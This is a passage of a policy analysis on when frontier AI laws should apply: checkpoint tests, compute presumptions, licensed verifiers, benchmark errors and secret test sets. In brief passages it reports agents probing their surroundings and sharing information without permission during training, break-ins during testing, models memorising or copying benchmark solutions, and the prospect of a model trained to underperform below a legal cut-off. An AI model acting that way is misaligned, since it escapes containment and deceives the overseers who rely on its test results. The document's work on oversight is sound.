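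A law based on checkpoints would need to specify how far apart the tests may be. A score can rise between two tests, so protections have to start below the level that worries the legislature. If a model becomes dangerous at 60 out of 100 and its score could rise by 10 points before the next test, the developer should have its protections ready at 50. If testers might also underestimate the model by 15 points, as in the earlier safety margin example, the figure falls to 35. More frequent tests would reduce the 10-point allowance but not the 15-point one, which is probably larger during training. A checkpoint from pre-training hasn't yet learned to follow instructions or use tools, so it will underperform unless testers first give it some post-training.

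The spacing of tests also needs to reflect the kind of training. Spacing them by compute is reasonable during pre-training. But reinforcement learning can change a model's skill at using tools with a small share of the total compute, so a rule that required a test after every doubling of compute might require none during that stage. Requiring a test after a fixed number of days, or at the start and end of each stage, would avoid this.

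Full evaluations are too slow to repeat at every checkpoint. The Code's 20 business days are about as long as the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release. Checkpoint testing would have to rely mostly on quick tests, with a full evaluation when one of them gave a worrying result.

Training records can also provide a warning. When OpenAI reviewed a run that had contributed to the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and shared information without permission as training went on. Monitoring at the time might have revealed this without a separate test. But OpenAI had improved its monitors after the incident to detect this behaviour, and monitors without those improvements could have missed some of it.

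Checkpoint tests also pose some of the danger they are meant to detect. A thorough test gives an unfinished model tools and removes its safeguards, and the July break-in happened under these conditions. The more often a law requires such tests, the more it needs a separate rule on containing them.

### Presuming coverage until the tests are done

A law can avoid depending on early measurements by presuming that a model is covered until tests show otherwise. The presumption can rest on the compute the developer plans to use, which is close to what the EU does. Article 52 of the AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission, and that period can start as soon as the provider learns that its model will pass 10^25 operations or have high-impact capabilities. Recital 112 explains that large runs take considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute up front, so they can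 know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

Suppose a developer approves a run of 5 × 10^25 operations on 1 March. Training lasts from 1 April to 30 June, and the first full test results arrive on 31 July.

| Event that starts the two weeks | Date | Notification due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer approves the run | 1 March | 15 March |
| Run passes 10^25 operations, at a constant pace | About 19 April | About 3 May |
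| Tests show high-impact capabilities | 31 July | 14 August |

A compute threshold can give the regulator notice before training starts, five months earlier than test results would. The words "becomes known" leave some room for delay, because a developer could delay its final decision on the run's size and claim not to know yet whether the run would cross the threshold. A statute could close this gap by starting the two-week notification period when the developer reserves enough computing for a run above the threshold.

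The developer of a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can say that it won't know whether the model matches the most advanced ones until after testing. Because forecasts of capability are poor, this will often be true. Early notification therefore works least well for efficient models, the ones a capability trigger is supposed to bring under regulation.

A presumption based on test results from the developer's earlier models could cover some of these. Until a new model had its own results, the law would treat it as at least as capable as the best model the developer had already tested. If security and monitoring duties had applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, they would also have applied to OpenAI's next models from the first day of training, even if better methods had reduced the compute those models needed.

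Without limits, the presumption would cover every small or specialised model from a leading company. It would be wasteful, for example, to protect Claude Haiku 5.5 throughout its training in the same way as Anthropic's largest model. The law could apply the presumption only to models trained with, say, at least a tenth of the earlier model's compute, or trained on its outputs, which would cover distillation. The presumption wouldn't cover a company with no earlier model, so the law would still need a compute threshold for newcomers.

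The presumption would also be too low when a new model improves greatly on the last one. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so presuming that it was at Sol's level would have understated the danger. For weight security and containment, a cautious law could set the presumption for each new flagship model one tier above its predecessor. The stricter precautions would cost more, but only for a limited time.

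Duties based on an earlier model should end if they prove unnecessary, like the provisional duties that Heim and Koessler would attach to compute. The developer would secure the weights, isolate its tests and monitor the agents from the start. It could ask to be released from these duties once a full evaluation showed that the model was less capable than the law had presumed. A low score on an unfinished checkpoint shouldn't be enough, because later training could raise it.

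## Who runs the tests and who vouches for them

A regulator will want to know who ran the evaluation before it releases a developer from duties because of a low score. Developers now usually run their own evaluations. OpenAI, for example, led the testing of Astra, compared the results with its own definition of the Critical level and announced the conclusion. A law could instead rely on a private evaluator hired by the developer, an evaluator licensed by the government, or a government institute.

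| | Self-testing | Paid private evaluator | Licensed evaluator | Government institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the tester | Developer | Developer | Usually the developer, from a list | Government, or both by agreement |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Usually the developer | Taxpayers |
| Access to the model | Complete | Whatever the contract allows | Set by law | Set by agreement or law |
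| Who answers for mistakes | Developer | Evaluator, through its contract and reputation | Evaluator, which can lose its licence | Government |

A developer's own staff know the model best and have the computing power to test it thoroughly, but they work for the company that would bear any duties triggered by a high score. Outsiders see less; after the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the three outside investigators had six days at OpenAI.

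A government institute doesn't need fees from developers, but it may have no right to see a model. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has no legal authority to regulate. He wants Congress to fund the center to develop testing methods that others can share. In the EU, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

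### The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July as H.R. 9925, sets out a detailed licensing scheme but is still a bill. In October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections.

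The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license "independent verification organizations" (verifiers). Only "very large" developers would have to hire one. These are companies above the bill's compute threshold that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

An applicant for a licence must first submit a plan listing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use and explaining how it will keep them up to date as models change. The plan also covers how the applicant will recommend corrections and check that the developer makes them, as well as its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications.

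Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry, which is a broader requirement than independence from a single client. The Under Secretary must also find that every part of the plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The second finding would be hard to justify while estimates of catastrophic risk remain uncertain. Expert panels would advise on both findings.

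The developer then chooses a licensed verifier and must give it timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer may impose only narrow security rules, and the verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

At least every six months, the verifier reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has another seven days to judge whether that is enough. If the verifier concludes that a model's new capabilities mean an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.

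The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, if the verifier lost its independence, or if changes in technology made its methods obsolete. For example, a verifier that still relied on ExploitBench after Astra's perfect score might have to replace it. A verifier could also lose its licence if the models it had approved posed an unacceptable level of risk, unless it had identified the problem and given adequate advice that the developer ignored.

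Losing the licence would be the main penalty for carelessness. The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless there is clear and convincing evidence that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without such protection, few organisations might risk assessing a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But it also means a verifier that negligently approved a dangerous model would owe the victims nothing.

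### If verifiers decided which models are covered

These verifiers judge whether the developer manages risk well enough. They don't decide whether the law covers a model, because training compute, revenue and spending determine that before a verifier starts work.

King proposes that the law also treat a model as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any one of several benchmarks chosen by the Department of Commerce. Licensed verifiers are the obvious candidates to run those benchmarks, but the scheme would need several changes.

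Each verifier now proposes its own methods. That is reasonable when the results serve only as advice, and King regards competition between verifiers as a strength. But if the results decided which models the law covers, developers could choose the most convenient test. Under the 80 percent cut-off in the earlier ARC-AGI-3 example, OpenAI could have kept Astra out of the law by hiring a verifier that used the standard harness. The government would therefore have to set one method for all verifiers.

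The verifiers would also need access to companies that the law doesn't yet cover. Those companies have no duty to hire a verifier, so the law would need a separate rule about who must be tested. That rule could use a modest compute threshold or a developer's results on cheap general benchmarks.

Verifiers' financial incentives would change as well. A verifier that found a model to be covered would probably gain years of further work assessing the developer, but a verifier known for such findings would attract fewer developers. There's no reason to expect these opposing incentives to cancel out.

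The bill's rules on mistakes wouldn't fit either. Its immunity covers losses from catastrophes, but if a verifier wrongly placed a developer under the law, the developer would suffer an ordinary financial loss and could perhaps sue over it. It would be safer for the verifier to certify only the score and the test conditions, and for a government official to apply the cut-off and take responsibility for the decision.

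### Illinois, California and Anthropic's draft

Two states have passed laws on outside auditors. These also deal with how companies manage risk rather than with which models the law covers.

| | FRONTIER Act | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Bill in the House | Law, audits from 2028 | Law, registry by 2029 | Private draft |
| Entry requirement | Licence | Demonstrated competence | Registration | Registration |
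| What the outsider examines | Adequacy of risk management | Compliance with the law | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The developer and its models |
| Must developers hire one? | Yes, very large ones | Yes, large ones | No | Yes, covered ones |
| Rule on pay | Left to regulations | Not tied to the result | Reasonable fee allowed | Not tied to the result |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July and that the Californian and New York laws on which it is modelled lack its audit requirement. Under the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, this requirement applies to developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million.

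The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. Those rules require the developer to describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities, so an auditor could find that the company had skipped a test it promised to run. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the test was any good. It gives the auditor access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but doesn't mention the model itself. The developer may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents at the developer's premises.

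An auditor with these powers could confirm that OpenAI had recorded a score of 62.7 percent for Astra, but might not be able to rerun the test with the other harness. Under a capability trigger, auditors would need the right to run the model itself.

The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026), which became law on 9 September, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls that state law requires for AI systems. Auditors must list the standards they use and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The registry makes auditors easier to find and to report for misconduct, but the law doesn't require the state to check their competence before registering them, and the registry must include a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

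AB 1405's independence rules are more specific than those in Illinois. An auditor may not review its own work, or assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining a client for a year after the audit, but the final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit. Accountancy firms can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards instead.

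A companion law, the California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026), comes closer to the FRONTIER Act. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating verifiers, and applicants must list their benchmarks and methods. But the law expressly doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. An earlier version would have rewarded those that did by presuming, in some lawsuits, that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in court but doesn't decide the case.

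Anthropic's draft is the least certain of the four. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described it as early and private on 5 November. According to CNA, the draft would have evaluators register with the Department of Commerce and periodically assess the company and its models. They would have to report an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

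A federal law might displace the Illinois audits before they begin. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote for the bill's sponsors, names Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that the bill's limits on state regulation target. The Illinois law partly prepares for this by letting developers comply through federal rules that include equivalent audits.

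### What laboratory accreditation would require

Testing laboratories in other fields already have a way to show that their results are reliable. An accreditation body examines a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration, and accredits it for particular methods, so accreditation to measure lead in water doesn't cover tests of food. Accreditation is evidence of competence and sound procedure, but a manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify, so it doesn't remove the need for an outside tester.

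The standard requires laboratories to use methods that are valid for their purpose. Chemists can check a method by adding a known amount of lead to a clean sample and seeing whether the laboratory finds it. AI testers can similarly train a model to hide a known ability and check whether their elicitation recovers it. This works for skills such as programming. It is much harder to validate a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can safely run the real project to check the result.

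Laboratories must also evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. AI testers can already do this for chance variation. For example, GPT-4o's score on the science questions has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Testers have no comparable figure for the error from weak elicitation, which mostly makes scores too low, by an amount that depends on abilities the testers didn't find.

The standard's third relevant requirement is that laboratories monitor their results against those of others where suitable comparisons exist. Suppose two laboratories test the same model on the 100 flawed programs, and one reports 20 solved while the other reports 45. A common check divides the difference between the results by their combined uncertainty:

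*E* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

Here *x* is each laboratory's result and *U* is about twice its standard error. The uncertainties are 8.0 and 9.9 points, so *E* is 25 ÷ 12.8, or about 2. A value above 1 means that the laboratories disagree by more than their stated uncertainty can explain. In the earlier example, they disagreed because only one tester used a harness. Both used the same programs, so they share some chance error, and the disagreement is even more serious than *E* indicates.

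Comparisons like this are still uncommon in AI testing. OpenAI made an informal one when it reran ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it could do because ARC Prize's harness and the games were available to examine. But OpenAI was testing its own product and knew which features to restore. A better comparison would give two independent teams the same model and written method, and keep each from seeing the other's results until both had finished.

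An accreditation body could probably accredit a laboratory today for running a fixed set of general benchmarks under a fixed protocol. It would have trouble accrediting one for expert judgements such as Anthropic's CB-2 decisions. The FRONTIER Act is meant to license verifiers for this harder task, but it doesn't expressly require them to state their uncertainty or compare results with one another. The Under Secretary could add both requirements by regulation.

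### When the tested company pays

The usual safeguard against bias is to forbid payment that depends on the result. Illinois does this, and so does the FRONTIER Act for a separate group of auditors who check each year that large developers follow their own safety frameworks. But the bill leaves the Under Secretary to set the rules on conflicts of interest and funding for the licensed verifiers, whose work involves much more judgement.

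The ban stops a developer from offering a bonus for a low score, but the developer can still hire a different verifier next time. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report would raise its chance of losing the contract from 10 to 40 percent. The report would cost the verifier $1.5 million in expected revenue the following year, even though no payment depended on the result. The problem is worse when there are few clients, and the FRONTIER Act would require only the very largest companies to hire a verifier.

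King expects competition to keep standards high because developers will avoid verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive. But this doesn't reward verifiers for being strict, and a developer would get more value from a fast, cheap verifier that found nothing wrong. The threat of losing a licence gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but only if the government can tell when they have been too lenient.

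Under the bill, the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, and the wording seems to allow a different verifier to carry it out. If the Under Secretary repeated one report in ten at random, a verifier that wrote ten reports over five years would have a 65 percent chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.9^10). Repeating assessments would work better for test scores than for judgements about whether risk management is adequate, because two honest experts may disagree on those judgements.

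A stronger remedy is to stop developers from choosing their testers and paying them directly. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), suggests government funding or a common pool so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. The reported version of Anthropic's draft bill, however, lets companies pay their evaluators directly. For a capability trigger, the regulator should collect a fee from every developer whose model needs testing and assign the tester itself, so that testers have nothing to gain from the company by being lenient.

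### The shortage of testers

These safeguards depend on having enough qualified testers to choose from. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes four business groups that called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The groups were opposing AB 1405, so they had reason to exaggerate. But the FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to share some of the concern. The bill includes a yearly report on whether verifiers can meet demand. The duty to hire a verifier begins up to a year after the government licenses the first one able to take on a client, so it would never begin if none qualified.

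Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. King hopes that former engineers from those companies will set up verifiers, but they may still own shares in their old employer or hope to return. California's 12-month rule is a sensible compromise for former employees, since it keeps them away from their own recent work without excluding them from the field. The FRONTIER Act also helps by letting verifiers subcontract specialised work, such as chemistry, to people who must follow the same rules.

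The number of people needed depends on what the law requires them to test. Suppose 50 models a year need a full evaluation in four areas of risk, and each area takes three people 20 business days, the period described as appropriate in the EU's Code. That is 12,000 days of work a year, or about 55 full-time staff. This isn't a large staff for a government programme, but many of these people would have to be specialists in fields such as virology or attacks on software.

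Running the six general benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would take far fewer people. They limit each benchmark to three days' work per model, so testing the same 50 models would take at most 900 working days, or about four people for a year. A regulator could hire that team itself now and reserve the scarce specialists for the models that score well.

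## Keeping the tests in law up to date

In 2025, when Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed the benchmarks that this team would run, they thought that HumanEval, the programming test, might no longer separate the best models, and that MMLU-Pro would soon have the same problem. This is saturation, in which leading models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark can't tell them apart. A test named in a law can also be contaminated, meaning that its questions or answers are in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. Researchers also keep finding errors, such as wrong answer keys, in tests that experts have already checked.

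Saturation doesn't affect a fixed threshold well below the maximum score. A law covering any model that solves 60 of the 100 flawed programs works just as well when the best models solve all of them. But if the threshold follows the frontier, as the EU's definition does, the regulator needs a test on which the best models still differ. Contamination and errors in the test can misclassify models under either rule. Contamination mostly lifts weaker models over the threshold, and errors mostly keep capable ones below it.

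### Corrections to FrontierMath

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them, and the hardest can take a researcher several days to solve. Epoch AI still had to correct the set at least twice in the first half of 2026.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists corrections to two problems in January 2026. For one, the grading software was at fault, so Epoch AI could regrade saved answers. The other had a faulty problem statement, so Epoch AI reran it on every model that had scored above 10 percent on the tier. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers by May, and the final figure was 42 percent. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version released on 12 June corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and dropped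 seven, leaving 43.

All models' scores rose after errors in the FrontierMath problems were corrected, but their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. If a law had used a fixed score as its threshold, the correction alone could have made the law apply to a model that had not changed.

Two of the remaining 43 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally bases its scores on the other 41, so each wrong answer lowers a score by 2.4 points. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a test saturated when the three best models score within one point of the maximum, which here would require three perfect scores.

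### How errors lower the maximum

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report from a real software project and checks the model's fix with hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500. Progress had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in at least 59.4 percent of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a specific function name that was not in the bug report, so many correct repairs failed.

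That percentage amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. A perfect programmer working only from the bug reports would therefore score about 84 percent, and the best model was already within three points of that. Under Hobbhahn and colleagues' definition, the benchmark wouldn't have counted as saturated until three models reached 99 percent. A model could reach that score only by guessing or remembering details that the problems left out.

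Some models remembered parts of the benchmark. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it referred to a setting introduced in a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score, though earlier models may have solved some of them too.

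OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

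The highest honest score on SWE-bench Pro is hard to work out. OpenAI's agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, while its human reviewers found 249. Some of these tasks have lenient tests that accept incomplete repairs, which raises scores. Excluding the lenient tasks, the two reviews found 23 and 25 percent of the benchmark broken, for a maximum score of 75 to 77 percent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable, for a maximum of 76 to 85 percent. The best score, 80.3 percent, is above the first range and inside the second, so a regulator couldn't tell whether a higher honest score was possible.

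Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the official maximum to allow for such errors. That is sensible, but the regulator would need its own audit to decide how far to lower it. The audit should also cover some of the problems that models solve, since checking only failures would miss tests that are too lenient.

### The 2025 basket

The table gives the best scores from Hobbhahn and colleagues' worked example and their comments on each benchmark.

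| Benchmark | Best score, February 2025 | Comment in the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.3% | Possibly almost saturated with elaborate prompts |
| GPQA-diamond | 71.7% | Clearly not saturated |
| MATH-level-5 | 95.2% | Apparently not saturated |
| HumanEval | 97.0% | Plausibly saturated by May 2025 |

A model with perfect scores on all four tests would get 4.90 on the study's overall scale. The best model in the example, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 3.11, so later models can gain at most 1.8 points, less than the 2.1 points between GPT-4o and o3-mini. Errors in the questions reduce the possible gain further.

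GPQA-diamond had the most room for improvement, but it might never count as saturated under the official definition. That requires a score of at least 99 percent, so a model can miss only one of the 198 questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspect that some questions are unanswerable or have the wrong answer marked as correct. If just two are faulty, a model that knows every correct answer scores 98.99 percent and falls short. A model that scores 96 percent has missed eight questions, but if six of those were faulty, it made only two real mistakes. The standard error at that score is 1.4 points, so a two-point difference between leading models could easily be chance.

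SWE-bench Verified was the fifth benchmark in the basket, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it about seven months after the study's last revisions in July 2025. A random sample of 50 of its problems, the number the study recommends, would contain about eight of the flawed ones.

The study's selection criteria also favour older tests. It suggests more than 100 citations as a sign that a benchmark is widely accepted, and it requires public questions if developers are to test their own models. By July 2025, the older HumanEval had 5,561 citations, compared with 516 for MMLU-Pro. A new benchmark takes time to collect citations, and its questions can enter training data in the meantime, so a regulator that waited for wide acceptance could adopt a test shortly before it stopped being useful. Keeping the questions secret would reduce contamination but would not prevent saturation or correct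 errors.

### How long it takes to change the law

Hobbhahn and colleagues would apply their six-month review to the benchmarks and testing instructions as well as the threshold. Whether a government can do this depends on where the law puts all three.

If the statute itself names the tests, the legislature has to amend it to change them. The EU's recent amendments to the AI Act took just over eight months, even though lawmakers had fast-tracked them, according to Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. The Commission proposed them on 19 November 2025, and the Parliament and Council adopted them in June 2026 (Mondaq, *The AI Digital Omnibus*). They came into force on 27 July 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). California's yearly review doesn't remove the need for legislation, because the Department of Technology can only recommend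 new definitions to the legislature.

The AI Act also offers a shorter route, the delegated act, which lets the European Commission change or add to non-essential parts of a law without a new statute. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council. Either of them can block it within three months, or extend that period by another three. The act can take effect sooner if both confirm that they won't object.

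Article 51(3) sets no deadline, and the Commission decides when an update is "necessary". Citing an internal document, Bertuzzi reported in February that the Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk (*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, 2026). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold. If the Commission takes this long to revise one number, it seems unlikely to adopt a new set of benchmarks every six months without a legal deadline.

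In the United States, Congress could let an agency name the tests by regulation, as King proposes for the Department of Commerce. Agencies normally have to publish a draft, consider public comments and explain the final rule, which then takes effect at least 30 days later. The process often takes more than a year, and developers can challenge the rule in court. Congress could set a faster procedure for replacing a test.

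A law can also refer to a document that someone else maintains, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A fixed reference adopts one version, such as FrontierMath as it stood at launch. This makes it clear what the law requires, but any errors in that version remain in force until an official adopts the next one. US federal agencies have to use fixed references because the rules on incorporation limit them to the approved edition.

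An open reference adopts the document "as revised", so corrections apply at once. But it also lets whoever maintains the test change which models the law covers. With an open reference to FrontierMath, Epoch AI would have raised models' legal scores on 12 June without any government decision. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which would be hard to defend if the benchmark determined the legal duties of OpenAI and its competitors. In the United States, an open reference to a private body's test could also face a constitutional challenge for giving that body legislative power.

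Official standards bodies are more accountable than a private benchmark developer, but they are slow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. By then, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

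| Route | Time for a change |
| --- | --- |
| Amending the statute | About eight months in the EU when fast-tracked |
| Delegated act under Article 51(3) | Usually three to six months after adoption, plus drafting and consultation |
| US agency rule, including a new fixed reference | Often more than a year |
| New European standard | Almost three and a half years for the first one on AI |
| Open reference to an existing test | None after the test is revised |

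The Commission could update the tests by delegated act every six months if it drafted each act while the Parliament and Council were still examining the last one. But the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, so even a prompt update could name a test that was close to saturation by the time it took effect.

It would be better for the statute to describe the level of ability that triggers regulation and give the regulator a quick procedure for choosing tests. The regulator should also be able to suspend a faulty test immediately, without waiting for a replacement. Models already covered would stay covered in the meantime, so an error in a benchmark couldn't suddenly end a developer's safety duties.

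### Carrying a threshold over to a new test

When the regulator replaces a test, it has to find the score on the new test that represents the same ability as the old threshold. The simplest method is to run the reference model on the new test and use its score as the new threshold. But that model may be unusually good or bad at the new questions, or its developer may have withdrawn it.

Exam boards use overlapping questions for this purpose. The new test includes some questions from the old one, and differences in performance between the two groups show how much harder the new questions are. Item response theory, a statistical method for analysing test answers, turns this comparison into a formula. In its simplest version, a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability *P*, where

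*P* / (1 − *P*) = *e*^(*θ* − *b*)

The left side is the odds of a correct answer. If one question is harder than another, every model's odds on it are lower by the same factor.

The old test has 100 flawed programs and a threshold of 60. For simplicity, this example assumes that those programs are all equally difficult. The regulator writes a new test with 20 of the old programs and 80 harder ones. A model solves 75 percent of the old programs and 50 percent of the new ones. Its odds of solving a program are therefore 3 to 1 for the old programs and 1 to 1 for the new ones, which is a third as high.

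A model at the old threshold solves 60 percent of the old programs, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing by 3 gives odds of 0.5 to 1 for the new programs, so the model would solve one in three of them. On the new test, it would solve 12 old programs and about 27 new ones. The new threshold is therefore 39 out of 100, which represents the same ability as 60 percent on the old test.

One model isn't enough to set the threshold reliably. Because there are only 20 old programs, its score on them has a standard error of almost 10 points. An error of up to that size could put the threshold on the new programs anywhere from 21 to 44 percent, instead of at 33. Testing 30 similar models would narrow the range to between 31 and 35 percent.

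Testing more models wouldn't help if they had all seen the old programs in training. Suppose memorization raises their score on those programs from 75 to 90 percent, while they still solve half of the new ones. The new programs would then appear to divide the odds of success by 9 instead of 3, and the threshold on them would fall from 33 to 14 percent. The law would then cover much weaker models. SWE-bench Verified would therefore be a poor source of overlapping questions.

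The link also fails if the old test is saturated, because when every model solves all 20 old programs, the results no longer show how much harder the new ones are. Weaker models can still provide that information, but the regulator would do better to introduce each new test while the old one still separates most models.

The formula also assumes that both tests measure the same ability. Suppose a regulator used results from Hobbhahn and colleagues to convert a threshold of 50 percent on GPQA-diamond into an equivalent one on MATH-level-5. The formula gives 54 percent with GPT-4o's scores on the two tests, but 63 percent with Mistral Large's, because Mistral Large is better at mathematics. Averaging over many models would produce a single figure, but it would depend on which models the regulator included. Converting a threshold from question-and-answer tests to long software tasks would probably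 be even less reliable.

Errors also build up with each link. If each link adds an independent standard error of 2 points, four updates over two years would add a standard error of about 4 points. The regulator could limit this by keeping a range of older models available and testing them again on each new version. Where it can't, it should periodically reconsider which abilities the law needs to cover and set a new threshold directly.

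## Secret test questions and the duty to publish the law

Overlapping questions can link an old test to a new one only if models haven't memorized them, so a regulator has good reason to keep some questions from developers and the public. These questions are called a withheld test set. Suppose the law covers any model that solves at least 60 of the 100 flawed programs. If the programs are public, a developer can train its model on the solutions, or train it to fail just enough of them to stay below 60. Keeping the programs secret prevents both, but it also prevents the developer from running the test itself, and the developer may learn that the law covers its model only when the regulator sends it the score.

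The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagines a king called Rex who writes a legal code and announces that he will decide cases by it but keep its contents secret. Fuller counts failing to make rules known to those who must follow them as one of eight ways to fail to make law at all. He also argues that laws should be published even if few people read them, because publication lets people criticise the laws and check whether officials are following them.

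Both reasons apply to a capability trigger. If the cut-off were secret, an official could lower it to catch one company or raise it to spare another without anyone outside the regulator noticing. If the ability being tested were secret, nobody could object that it was the wrong one to measure. Neither reason as clearly requires the regulator to publish every question.

### What has to be public

A developer can prepare for the law without seeing the test questions if it knows the test's subject, conditions, scoring rule, cut-off and error rate, and has some sample questions. Its engineers can use the subject and samples to identify which ability to measure in their own tests, and the conditions, scoring rule and cut-off to work out which result would trigger the duties.

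Developers can use the error rate to judge how far to trust their own forecasts. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its model can solve 57 percent of programs of this kind. On 100 new programs of the same difficulty, the model would reach the cut-off of 60 about three times in ten. A model that can solve 50 percent would reach it about three times in 100. The developer of the first model should get ready to comply, while the developer of the second can reasonably expect to be exempt. If experts mark the answers, the regulator should also publish the marking criteria and how often two markers disagree.

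An honest developer would gain little from knowing the exact questions before a test, because its duties to protect the model's weights or report incidents don't depend on them. Knowing the questions would mainly help a developer change the model's score without changing its ability. After the test, an honest developer has a good reason to see the questions, because some of the official answers may be wrong, as Epoch AI found with FrontierMath. Secrecy is therefore easier to justify before a test than after it.

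If the cut-off were secret as well as the questions, developers couldn't tell whether a score of 57 percent would trigger regulation. A regulator might want to keep it secret so that developers can't aim just below it, but secret questions already make that hard.

The duties should also begin only after the developer has received its result and had time to comply, and the law should not punish the developer for what it did before then. Otherwise, a developer could break the law without any way of knowing that the law applied. Duties that must begin earlier can depend on facts the developer already has, such as how much compute it plans to use.

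### Unpublished rules in EU law

In September 2005, security staff at Vienna airport found tennis racquets in Gottfried Heinrich's hand luggage. He boarded with them anyway, and staff told him to leave the plane. The Austrian authorities relied on a list of prohibited articles in an annex to an EU regulation, but the European Commission had never published the annex. The Court of Justice held in *Gottfried Heinrich* (2009) that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals, because they must be able to find out exactly what their obligations are.

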